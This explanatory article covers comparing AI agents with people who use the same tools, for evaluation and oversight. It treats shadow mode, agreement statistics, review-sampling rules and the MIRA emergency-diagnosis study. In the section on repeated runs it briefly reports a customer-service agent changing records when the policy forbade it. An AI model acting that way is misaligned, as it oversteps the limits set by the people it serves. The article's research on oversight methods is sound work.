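# Using humans on the same tools as a baseline for overseeing AI agents

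## What it means to give people and agents the same tools

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same cases that an AI system receives. Researchers use it to put a test score in context, since a score of 80% is below the human level if people score 95% and above it if they score 60%. AI systems now carry out tasks in addition to answering questions, which allows a closer comparison. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, and it has a fixed set of actions, such as searching a database or making a payment. An organisation can give a person the same set of actions, have both decide the same case, and see where they differ. The differences help it judge how far to trust the agent and which of the agent's decisions a person should check.

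An online shop employs a refund clerk and is trying out an agent for the same job. Both have five tools: look up an order, read the refund policy, message the customer, issue a refund, and escalate to a supervisor. These actions and the information they return make up the *tool interface*. A customer writes 34 days after buying a lamp to say that it arrived cracked. The policy allows refunds for 30 days but makes an exception for damage in transit. The clerk issues a refund, but the agent refuses one. The request is a *matched case* because both a human and an agent decided it, and the clerk's decisions over several hundred such requests form the shop's *human baseline*. The clerk made an *independent decision* because she hadn't seen the agent's. If she had read the agent's refusal and approved it, that would have been an *endorsement*. The customer received only the clerk's answer because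 the shop was running the agent in *shadow mode*, in which the agent works on live requests and the shop records its decisions without carrying them out.

The two decisions on the lamp conflict, so somebody should review the case. Choosing cases for review because the human and the agent disagreed is *disagreement sampling*, and the further judgment that settles which decision was right is *adjudication*. The *reference standard* (often called the gold standard) is whatever the shop treats as the correct answer when it scores decisions, whether the clerk's decision or a supervisor's ruling. Comparing decisions does not reveal a *shared error*, in which the human and the agent make the same mistake. If the clerk and the agent both overlook the exception for damage, both refuse, and nobody reviews the case because the decisions agree.

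Researchers already test agents on similar work. *τ²-Bench* (2025) tests customer-service agents. Under its written retail policy, the agent must first establish who the customer is, must deny requests that break the policy, and may transfer the customer to a human only when it cannot handle the request with its own actions. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) reports that the retail policy is 1,158 words long and that there are 15 tools. The telecom policy in the same test is 3,715 words long.

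### Origins

The idea of a shared interface has a fairly clear precursor in a method for training a model. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI taught its language model GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions with a text-based web browser. The model could run a search, follow a link, find or quote a passage, scroll, and stop to write its answer. GPT-3 could not initially produce these commands in the right format, so OpenAI hired contractors to answer questions through a graphical version of the same browser and trained the model on about 6,000 of their sessions. Because the contractors already had the model's tools, comparing their answers directly with the model's took little extra work. On questions held back from training, human judges preferred the best model's answers to the contractors' 56% of the time, with ties counted as half.

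Shadow mode is older and comes from ordinary software engineering. Neal Lathia, in *Shadow mode deployments* (2020), recommended releasing any system that makes complex decisions in one of three states: off, on, or shadow. Lathia's team had built text classifiers to trigger automatic answers to customers, but did not trust them enough to switch them on. The team ran the classifiers on live conversations, logged each decision without sending the automatic answers, and had staff evaluate a sample. Within days, the team knew how often the classifiers were right when they proposed an answer, and how many of the suitable conversations the classifiers caught.

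### What has to match

For the clerk's and the agent's decisions to be comparable, six things should match: the actions available, the information those actions return, the instructions, the time and effort allowed, the form of the answer, and the incentives. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against people, covers most of these by requiring the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. A shared tool interface gives the clerk and the agent the same actions, usually gives them the same information, and partly fixes the form of the answer. Instructions, time and incentives depend on how people organise the work.

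Even when people and agents are given the same tools, the actions and information available to each need checking. In WebGPT, the model had no memory of its earlier steps, so its screen text included a summary of past actions that the contractors did not see. The model could also scroll two or three steps at once, which the contractors could not. Nakano and colleagues list these small differences. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) found a larger one in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, where 50 people and a set of AI agents rated Italian news sites by the same procedure: choose five criteria out of six, rank them, read the homepage and up to two articles, and call the site reliable or unreliable. The people rated 37 sites, but the agents could rate only 27 of them because some sites blocked automated page retrieval. The missing ratings made that difference visible, but others can go unnoticed.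 If the shop's order lookup shows the clerk a photograph of the cracked lamp and gives the agent only a file name, both will still reach a decision, and the shop may attribute any disagreement to judgment.

Some studies give people and models the same task but different interfaces. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), people worked in graphical interfaces and models received structured text, though both read the situation, formed a belief about how risky it was, and then acted. This design is reasonable for comparing attitudes to risk, but it is weaker for judging whether an agent handles a particular case as well as a person would, because the interfaces may account for some of the difference between them.

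People and agents may use the same written instructions differently. An agent in a test like τ²-Bench has the whole policy in its prompt, while a clerk may read those 1,158 words in her first week and work from memory afterwards. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, warn that people forget and tire where an algorithm does not, which can unfairly lower their scores, and that people also bring experience from outside the task, which can unfairly raise them. They suggest writing down what a task demands of people and what advantages people bring to it, then adjusting the design. The shop could simply keep the policy open on the clerk's screen.

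How well a model compares with people depends partly on how much time the people get. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about 960 images to 20 AI models and to people under four viewing conditions. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds, and the question only afterwards, were right 66.9% of the time. With the question first and no time limit, they reached 81.0%. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the people who had 80 milliseconds, but only six beat those with no limit. These were single questions about pictures, not refund cases with several steps, but giving a clerk three minutes and an agent unlimited steps would skew a comparison in the same way. Effort can differ even when the time limits seem fair. WebGPT's best model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picked the one to submit. The contractors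 took about 15 minutes per demonstration and had no such selection step. The 56% is therefore a result for the model plus considerable extra computation.

The answer format also affects scores. When Kang and colleagues replaced a choice between two answers with the original set of up to five, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. Some of that drop is due to chance, since a guess between two options is right half the time. Shared tools help because the person and the agent must both finish with an action from the same list, but the shop still has to decide how to score those actions. If the clerk refunds half the price and the agent escalates, the shop must decide whether these count as different decisions, or whether an escalation counts as a decision at all.

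Incentives are the hardest to match, and perhaps cannot be matched exactly. OpenAI paid its contractors by the hour, which removed one reason to rush. A clerk whose manager counts closed requests has a reason to avoid long cases. An agent has no wage, and the closest things it has to incentives are the wording of its instructions and whatever its training rewarded. Evaluators can still describe the difference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for reporting any differences between the AI evaluation and the human test, and mentions hourly pay with performance bonuses as one possible arrangement. Such reporting is rare. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering and found that 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested.

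Whether a mismatch is a fault depends on the purpose of the comparison. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a person or machine does on a given test, and competence, which is what they are capable of. People and machines can perform differently because researchers test them differently, even if they are equally competent. A shop that wants to know whether the agent would serve customers better than its current service should observe the clerk as she really works, tired and in a hurry. If it wants to use her decisions as the reference standard, it should give her the time and documents she needs to get them right. One set of human decisions will often not suit both purposes.

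### Three ways of getting a human decision

The shop can have the clerk decide each request without knowing the agent's decision, ask her to approve or reject the agent's decision, or use her past decisions from the files. People call all three "human agreement" with an agent, but each method measures something different.

A person's independent decision shows what they would have done without the agent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes a workflow in which a person and an AI system each make an initial decision separately and a human approves the final choice. The paper contrasts this with the usual practice of showing the expert the AI's recommendation first, which leaves the expert to sort good advice from bad. The agent also has to decide without seeing what the person did. If the clerk refunds the lamp at noon and the agent looks up the order at one, the agent will find the refund in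 the record.

People who endorse an answer have already seen it, and seeing it can greatly change their decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters invented the suggestions and planted the errors, so these figures do not predict what would happen with a real product in a clinic. The experiment does show that a specialist's approval of an answer can be a poor guide to the answer that specialist would have given alone.

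Past records are plentiful and easy to get, but nobody made them for this comparison. Lathia's team had trained its classifiers on conversations that staff had tagged by hand, and knew that some of the tags were unreliable. In the WebGPT study, OpenAI also compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers that Reddit users had already written to the same questions. Judges preferred the model's answers 69% of the time, compared with 56% against the contractors' answers. Nakano and colleagues nevertheless thought the comparison with contractors was more meaningful. Reddit answers seldom cite sources, which makes them hard to check; their style shows where they came from; many questions attract only a few careless replies; and people on that forum want an original, simple explanation more than a sourced one. The judges also worked from different instructions in the two comparisons,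 so the 13-point difference does not measure how much better the contractors' answers were than Reddit's. The shop's files have similar defects, since last year's clerk may have applied an older policy or known something from a phone call that nobody wrote down.

Only independent decisions on matched cases are a strict baseline, because only they show what people decide on the agent's own cases, under known conditions and without its influence. Endorsements are the right data for measuring how well human review catches an agent's mistakes. Records can be good enough for a first trial, before the shop spends a clerk's time on new decisions.

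### Three uses in oversight

The comparison can help an organisation decide whether to deploy an agent, which of its cases people should review, and when to loosen that review. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, describes how an organisation might record the evidence for these decisions. Under the protocol, an agent starts in shadow mode. It then moves to a trial, where its output can reach customers but a person reviews every result, and finally to production, where the organisation's policy determines what people review.

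The draft lists the agent's rate of agreement with human decisions as evidence for deciding whether to deploy it, along with incidents, cost, policy violations and how often the agent declines to decide. How strongly a given rate supports deployment is a separate statistical question. The draft leaves the thresholds to each organisation, which seems right, since a wrong refusal involving a lamp and a wrongly refused insurance claim do very different amounts of harm.

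Shahid and colleagues give an example rule for choosing which cases to review in production. A person reviews every task marked as highly critical and every task where the agent's stated confidence is below 0.70. Tasks between 0.70 and 0.85 get a spot check, and above 0.85 the organisation may skip review or check a sample. This rule relies heavily on the agent's own estimate of its confidence. Matched cases, which the clerk and the agent decide independently, provide an outside check. If the two disagree mostly over damaged goods, the shop can send damage claims to people however confident the agent is. But once the agent handles requests alone, the shop can keep sampling disagreements only if it pays for a second, independent decision.

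The difference between an endorsement and an independent decision matters most in practice when a shop loosens review. The draft's sample rule for promoting an agent requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations, low rates of rejection and override (cases where the reviewer changed the agent's output), and sign-off by a person. Reviewers make those rejections and overrides after seeing what the agent proposed. If they behave like the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, they will approve many wrong decisions, the override rate will stay low, and the shop will take this as a reason to review even less. Shahid and colleagues caution against treating overrides as automatic ground truth, because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. The same caution applies to approvals. A shop that wants a figure it can rely on when it cuts back review would do better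 to have clerks keep deciding a small share of requests without seeing the agent's answer.

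## What agreement between human and agent decisions measures

The simplest summary of a set of matched cases is the raw agreement rate, the share of cases on which the human and the agent made the same decision. A high rate does not by itself show that the agent is good, because the rate also depends on how common each decision is, how often the human is wrong, and whether the human and the agent tend to be wrong on the same cases.

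### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose the refund clerk and the agent each approve 95% of requests. If both decided at random at that rate, they would both approve 90.25% of requests (0.95 × 0.95) and both refuse 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). They would therefore agree on 90.5% of requests without reading any of them, and an observed agreement of 92% is barely better. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, puts agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

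κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. In 1,000 requests, the clerk and the agent both approve 910 and both refuse 10, and each refuses 40 that the other approves. Kappa is low because the agent refuses only 10 of the 50 requests that the clerk refuses.

The same problem appears in published tests of agents. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran customer-service agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations, partly for whether the agent had complied with the written policy. A rule that always answered "compliant" would have matched their final labels on an estimated 68.8% of all conversations. The four automatic evaluators that Im tested all scored lower, between 59.5% and 67.2%.

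Kappa can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Im and the colleague at first agreed about policy compliance on 65.0% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.32. After they met to settle the criterion and independently relabelled everything, they agreed on 74.2%, but kappa was 0.31. Both had begun to answer "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement too. Im also reported Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. AC1 rose from 0.32 to 0.60. For the clerk and the agent, AC1 would be 0.91, while kappa is 0.16 for the same decisions. The coefficients differ this much because they define chance agreement differently, so the shop would do better to report the four counts than to rely on either coefficient.

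### The ceiling set by human error

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for the clerk's mistakes. If two clerks each decide 90% of yes/no requests correctly, and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of requests and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. An agent that agrees with a clerk on 82% of requests may therefore be as accurate as a second clerk. An agent that never makes a mistake would agree with either clerk on 90% of requests. The shop might conclude that this agent gets 10% of requests wrong, when all of those errors are the clerk's.

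If the shop knows how often its clerk errs, it can try to work back to the agent's accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for a person who marks a model's answers right or wrong, and it carries over to matched decisions. Let s be the probability that the clerk's decision matches the agent's when the agent is right, and f the probability that it matches when the agent is wrong. If r is the observed agreement, the agent's true accuracy is

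θ = (r − f) / (s − f)

If s is 0.90 and f is 0.10, 85% agreement implies an accuracy of about 94%. If s is 0.88 and f is 0.12, the same agreement implies 96%, so small errors in estimating the clerk's s and f noticeably change the implied accuracy.

A larger danger is that human and agent errors may not be independent. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of human labels that are 90% correct. A flawless classifier would agree with 90% of them, but so would a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats every human error and errs on another tenth of the items. No amount of agreement data can distinguish the two. Resnick and colleagues doubt that any general assumption about how the errors relate is safe, since software may respond to different features of a case than people do.

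Weaker assumptions still put bounds on accuracy. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved that a model's agreement with human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy if, where the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The 80% classifier breaks this condition because it is wrong whenever the labels are. Xu and colleagues also derived an upper bound on human accuracy. Assuming that one person is at least as likely as usual to be right when another is right, two equally accurate clerks who agree on 82% of cases can each be right on at most 90.6% (the square root of 0.82). A model whose lower bound exceeds the human upper bound is more accurate than the average person. Even a flawless agent would agree with a clerk who is right 90% of the time on only 90% of cases, which is below the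 90.6% bound. This is one reason Xu and colleagues compare models with the combined labels of several people.

### A table of 10,000 matched cases

Refund requests usually allow more than two decisions, such as a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal or an escalation, so the clerk and the agent can both be wrong and still disagree. In an invented example, they independently decide 10,000 requests, and a supervisor with full records determines the right decision for each.

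| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk right | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Clerk wrong | 600 | 400 (300 of them the same wrong decision) | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The clerk is right on 90% of requests and the agent on 92%. They agree on 89% of requests, made up of the 8,600 that both get right and the 300 on which they make the same mistake. If the shop uses the clerk's decisions as the reference standard, the agent scores 89% and the clerk, by definition, 100%, so the agent looks worse even though it is right more often. If an update corrected the agent's mistakes on those 300 requests, its accuracy would rise to 95% and its agreement with the clerk would fall to 86%.

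The correction formula fails here too if the shop guesses its inputs. With s at 0.90 and f at 0.10, it gives an accuracy of almost 99% for an agreement of 89%. With the true values from the table, 0.935 for s (8,600 of 9,200) and 0.375 for f (300 of 800), it gives the correct 92%. The shop could learn f only by checking some of the cases on which the clerk and the agent agreed, because all 300 shared errors are among them.

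To decide whether the agent's two-point lead could be luck, the shop can use McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired yes/no outcomes. The test uses only the cases that one party got right and the other got wrong, because the rest do not favour either. If the two were equally accurate, those 1,000 cases should split about evenly. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

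(600 − 400)² / (600 + 400) = 40

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, and a value of 40 less than once in a billion. The test depends on the supervisor's rulings. If the clerk's decisions were the standard instead, no case could count as one that only the agent got right, so the agent could never score higher than the clerk.

Comparing the clerk and the agent on the same requests also takes fewer requests than comparing them on separate samples. If they decided different requests, the variance of the difference between their accuracy rates would be 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08, or 0.1636, divided by the number of requests each decided. When both decide the same requests, some of that variation cancels out, because a hard request tends to lower both scores. With the figures in the table, 0.1636 falls to 0.0996. For an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference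 at the usual 5% level, the shop would need about 1,950 matched requests, compared with about 3,200 for the clerk and another 3,200 for the agent if the samples were separate. The supervisor would therefore rule on some 4,400 fewer requests. If the clerk's and agent's errors were independent, matching would not reduce the variance, and the shop would need about 3,200 matched requests. The supervisor would still rule on only half as many requests as with separate samples.

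A small paired sample can easily miss a real difference. Im tested whether a software wrapper changed an agent's performance on 50 airline tasks. Seven tasks succeeded only with the wrapper and seven only without it, so the average scores were identical and McNemar's statistic was zero. But with only 14 tasks where the outcomes differed, the split had to be at least 12 to 2 to be statistically significant. That split is a difference of 20 percentage points over the 50 tasks, so the test could have missed a smaller effect.

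### Comparing an agent with several people

If the shop has several clerks, it might score the agent against their majority vote or average rating, but that score is not comparable with the agreement between two clerks. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests ratings of scientific figures, an AI agent came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two human raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. An average varies less than one person's rating, so these results do not show that the agent rates better than people do.

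Whether to combine people's answers depends on the task. When a case has no objectively right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier against one person at a time and averaging the scores. If 60% of people would call a comment abusive, a classifier that flags it agrees with 60% of them, but its score against the majority vote of a large panel approaches 100%. When there is an objective answer and an error is equally harmful whether or not the case was obvious, they recommend finding the true answer, since no fixed size of panel reliably replaces it. Most refund requests probably belong in the second group, because the policy determines the right decision. Resnick and colleagues also propose a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgment matches the classifier's performance.

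Another approach is to test whether the agent could take one person's place in a group. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed such a test for language models that label data. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label a random sample of cases.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each case, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as the person set aside.
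3. The model gets a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and the person gets a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. On a tie, both get a point. The researcher averages each side's points over all cases.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's average is significantly higher than the person's average minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests, so that on average at most 5% of the model's wins are false.
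6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three clerks and the agent decide 100 requests. The shop compares the agent's and the first clerk's decisions with those of the other two clerks. The agent is closer to them on 8 requests, the first clerk is closer on 12, and the two tie on 80. The agent's average is 0.88 and the clerk's is 0.92. With the allowance ε at 0.15, the agent wins against this clerk (p is about 0.008, low enough even after the correction), but with ε at 0.10 it does not (p is about 0.09). Depending on ε, the agent can therefore win against a clerk who was closer to her colleagues more often than it was.

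Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that a model saves more when it replaces expensive labour. Nearly all the models they tried passed with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. Their rule of thumb suits research labelling better than oversight. An organisation often pays for experts because mistakes would be serious, and in those cases it should probably set a lower ε. They do accept the seriousness of mistakes as a reason to choose another value.

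The test assumes that the group's answers approximate the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect average. An agent that repeats the majority's mistakes can therefore do better than one that corrects them. Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues advise reporting how well the annotators agreed with each other. The test can also be too easy when most cases fall into one category. In one set of ratings, the majority gave the top score to 89% of items, and a model that gave everything the top score would pass because of the ties. An agent that approves every refund could pass in the same way at a shop that approves 95% of them. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to cases from the rarer categories.

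Two of their variants may suit the shop better. If the supervisor is the only expert, the shop can test whether the agent or an ordinary clerk agrees with her more often. If the shop has established the right answers, it can score everyone against those and set ε to zero. Counting how many people the agent beats then avoids relying on a misleading average. If three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam, an agent that scores 70 beats their average of 60 but only one of the three people.

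The original test needs the same people throughout, but clerks on different shifts rarely decide the same requests. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the same people, although each case still needs at least three human answers. The procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and three human answers for each, replaces one answer with the model's, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. By default, the model passes if the data show with 95% confidence that disagreement rises by less than a tenth. For example, if human agreement on a chance-corrected scale is 0.60, agreement with the model included must stay above 0.56.

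Omar and colleagues checked the test on photographs with known labels, where people were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where most people are right. The test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the people, and a model that answers at random can pass when human agreement is close to zero. Both groups of researchers tested models that give one label per item. To apply their methods to an agent, the shop would have to treat the final decision on each request as the label, and would learn nothing about the steps that led to that decision.

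### Sample size, repeated runs and clustering

Calderon and colleagues set a minimum of 30 cases for their t-test and found that 50 to 100 were usually enough. In simulations, the test by Omar and colleagues accepted 88% of the models that were truly better than the people when it had 100 cases, and 98% when it had 200. Both tests need far fewer cases than the 1,950 in the refund example because they allow a fairly large shortfall, while the shop wanted to detect a difference of two points. Detecting rare errors also requires larger samples. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 3% of requests has about a 5% chance of making none in 100 requests.

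One overall result can also hide large differences between kinds of decision. Calderon and colleagues had models from 2024 rate images of skin lesions. All the models passed for colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The shop would need enough damage claims to test them separately.

An agent may decide the same request differently each time it runs, so a single run per request is a noisy measure of its decisions. Repeated runs reduce that noise but do not add new cases. Im recorded 2,160 conversations, 24 runs of each of 90 tasks across different models and settings. Two automatic scoring methods agreed on 56.2% of them. Im treated each task as a single unit when calculating the uncertainty, which gave a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. If the conversations had been independent, the margin would have been about 2 points. For estimating this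 agreement rate, the 2,160 conversations held about as much information as 220 independent ones.

The shop can score each request by the share of the agent's runs that match the clerk's decision, so two matches in three runs count as two-thirds agreement. Using the majority decision instead would measure a different system, unless the shop also plans to run the agent three times on every live request. Consistency between runs is weak evidence of accuracy. One of Im's scoring methods was a language model that judged each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it passed all 11 conversations in which Im and the colleague had confirmed that the agent changed a customer's record when the policy forbade any change.

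Human decisions cluster in a similar way, because a lenient clerk is lenient on many requests. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. If five clerks decide 200 requests each and ρ is only 0.02, the design effect is about 5, so the 1,000 requests carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. If 20 clerks decide 50 requests each, the 1,000 requests carry about as much information as 500 independent ones. A shop that wants to know how the agent compares with its clerks in general therefore gains more from adding clerks than from giving each clerk more requests. It should also assign the requests at random, or a clerk who gets the difficult ones will look less accurate than the others.

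### Reporting a human baseline

A reader can judge a human baseline only if the report describes the people and the conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to give the human performance statistics and justify any summary measure that differs from the one used for the model. If developers have no human baseline, it asks them to explain why one was not appropriate or feasible.

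Published reports usually give the score without the conditions. In the *HumanVQA* audit, 47 of the 49 reports with a human baseline gave a numerical result, but only one gave the screen resolution. For matched decisions, the most useful addition would be the table of counts, broken down by type of case, with the number of clerks and the number of agent runs per case. Readers can calculate kappa or McNemar's statistic from those counts. Im published both annotators' original labels alongside the final ones, so others can see how often the two disagreed before settling on an answer.

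## Experiments that put people on tools built for agents

In June 2026 *Nature* published a study in which ten physicians used an AI agent's tools to diagnose emergency patients. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, built the agent, MIRA, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It worked in a sandboxed electronic health record, which is hospital record software that holds real past cases but is not connected to a working hospital. MIRA diagnosed more cases correctly than the physicians did. The journal also published the referees' reports and the replies from Jakob Kather, the corresponding author, which show in unusual detail how far the shared tools made the comparison fair.

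### The simulated emergency department

Ferber and colleagues used 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from one American academic hospital between 2008 and 2019. All the patients had been admitted to the hospital, and each had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer.

*AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* uses a toolkit that EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre behind the study, describes as eleven tools with over 85,000 possible actions. Four of the tools order tests from fixed menus: 246 blood values, 28 urine values, 176 microbiology tests, and imaging by type and body region. The other seven look up earlier documents, examine the patient, search for a procedure, request a procedure, prescribe drugs, write a plan, and admit the patient with a diagnosis. Choosing an action was easier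 than it sounds. According to the study's supplement, 85,257 of the options are procedures, which the user finds through a search that returns at most ten at a time.

A second language model played the patient, answering questions in a chat using the documented history of the illness and the patient's usual medication. It was instructed not to reveal a diagnosis or invent symptoms. In a typical case, MIRA read the main complaint, questioned the patient and requested a physical examination, whose findings arrived as text from the record. It then ordered blood tests and a scan, read the results, prescribed treatment and admitted the patient. If the hospital had never run a requested test, the system returned "N/A".

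The physicians questioned the same simulated patient and had the same tools as MIRA, but they worked in a graphical interface with a chat window, menus and tick boxes, while MIRA called the underlying code. MIRA could take at most 20 conversational turns, and the physicians had no limit. Two separate groups of physicians covered 311 of the 574 cases. The first group had four residents (doctors still training in a specialty) and two specialists. The second had four board-certified physicians with seven to eleven years of experience. One physician from each group decided each of the 311 cases, so each case has three independent decisions, including MIRA's.

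### The diagnostic results

MIRA gave the right diagnosis in 87.8% of the matched cases, and the board-certified physicians did so in 78.1%. The mixed group's rate was about 72%, based on the paired counts in the supplement. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, attributes the 78.1% to a panel of six physicians, but the counts fit the group of four. The table compares the agent with the board-certified group on each condition.

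| Condition | Cases | Only MIRA right | Only the physician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 |
| All | 311 | 48 | 18 |

If MIRA and the physicians were equally accurate, a split as uneven as 48 to 18 would occur by chance about three times in 10,000, according to McNemar's test. The difference is not statistically significant for any single condition after correction for testing eight. The overall result is good evidence that MIRA did better than these four physicians on these cases, but weaker evidence about physicians in general, because there were only four. If they divided the cases evenly and the correlation between results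 from the same physician was only 0.02, the 311 cases would estimate physicians' accuracy about as precisely as 120 independent ones.

Against the board-certified group, MIRA's net lead was 5 out of 26 cases for pneumonia and 7 out of 45 for urinary infections, both larger shares than its 5 out of 43 for appendicitis. The gap was smallest for pancreatic cancer, where there was none, and for pulmonary embolism. These counts don't match a criticism of the study by the mathematician Wei Xing in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), a collection of expert comments. He said that the lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis, and that the gap was smallest for pneumonia and urinary infections. With so few cases per condition, though, none of these rankings is reliable.

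For oversight, the errors matter more than the averages. MIRA was wrong on 38 cases, and the board-certified physician was right on 18 of those. A hospital that reviewed every case on which the two diagnoses differed would have found at least those 18 errors. It would have found the other 20, which both got wrong, only where their wrong diagnoses differed. Reviewers would also have seen the 48 cases in which only the physician was wrong. The agent was right in 73% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right, so always siding with the physician would have introduced more errors than it corrected.

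### The same access, but a different fit

One referee understood the wish to compare like with like but objected that the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". The referee thought nobody should conclude from the study that the agent would be better at a doctor's real work, which involves much more than using a record system. Kather replied that the team had designed the study for parity. The doctors and the agent had the same tools and lists of tests, the interface closely resembled commercial record systems, and the only unequal limit, a cap on turns, applied to the agent. The study isolated the work doctors do through the record, which takes up much of their time in emergency departments. The team also revised the paper to avoid claims about other work and presented the agent as a partner for physicians.

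The reply establishes that both parties had equal access to the tools, but the same tools can still suit one user better than another. For example, MIRA requested a physical examination in 36 cases where the board-certified physician did not, while the reverse happened in 7. At the bedside, a doctor can press on a patient's painful stomach without ordering anything. In the simulation, the doctor had to select the examination from a menu and could forget to do so. The 36 omissions may be lapses in clinical judgment or in operating unfamiliar software, and the scores do not separate the two.

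Another referee had asked the team to survey the physicians on how realistic they found the simulation. Kather declined because the physicians would have had to rate it from memory long afterwards, and argued that their completing the tasks was "strong implicit validation" of its realism. This argument is weak because people can finish a task in an awkward interface but may do it worse than they would in a familiar one. The paper now lists the missing survey as a limitation. Asking each physician a few questions straight after the session would have taken little time and helped to distinguish bad decisions from problems caused by the menus.

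A referee raised a similar concern about the simulated patient. Hospital staff write up a patient's history afterwards as a coherent account, so the referee said a model working from it would behave like a "perfect historian", clearer and more orderly than a frightened person in an emergency room. In response, the team audited all 933 conversations (311 with the agent and 311 with each group of physicians) and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis. When they rephrased questions, the patient's answers stayed consistent 99.4% of the time. Kather added that any remaining tidiness in the patient's answers helped the agent and the physicians equally.

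The audit deals well with the worry that the patient leaked answers. It is less clear whether an easy patient helps the physicians and the agent equally. Doctors learn from how a person looks, moves and breathes, which a text chat removes, while a language model loses nothing because it works with text anyway. The team did test the agent on harder patients, including ones who insisted they were healthy or spoke only French. Kather reported no drop in performance, but the supplement shows falls of between 1 and 10 percentage points from 94% accuracy. None was statistically significant after correction, but with 80 cases per scenario, the tests could easily miss a moderate drop. The physicians did not face these patients, so it is unknown whether they would have coped better.

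### "Continue home meds"

In the first version of the paper, the largest gap between MIRA and the physicians was in prescribing the drugs that patients already took at home. MIRA's prescriptions matched 94.6% of these drugs and the physicians' matched 5.1%. A referee noticed that the scoring counted only drugs entered individually. MIRA was prompted to list every drug, but some physicians wrote "continue home meds", a normal instruction in an emergency department, and scored zero. The referee concluded that the gap measured whether the prompt was followed and had little to do with clinical competence.

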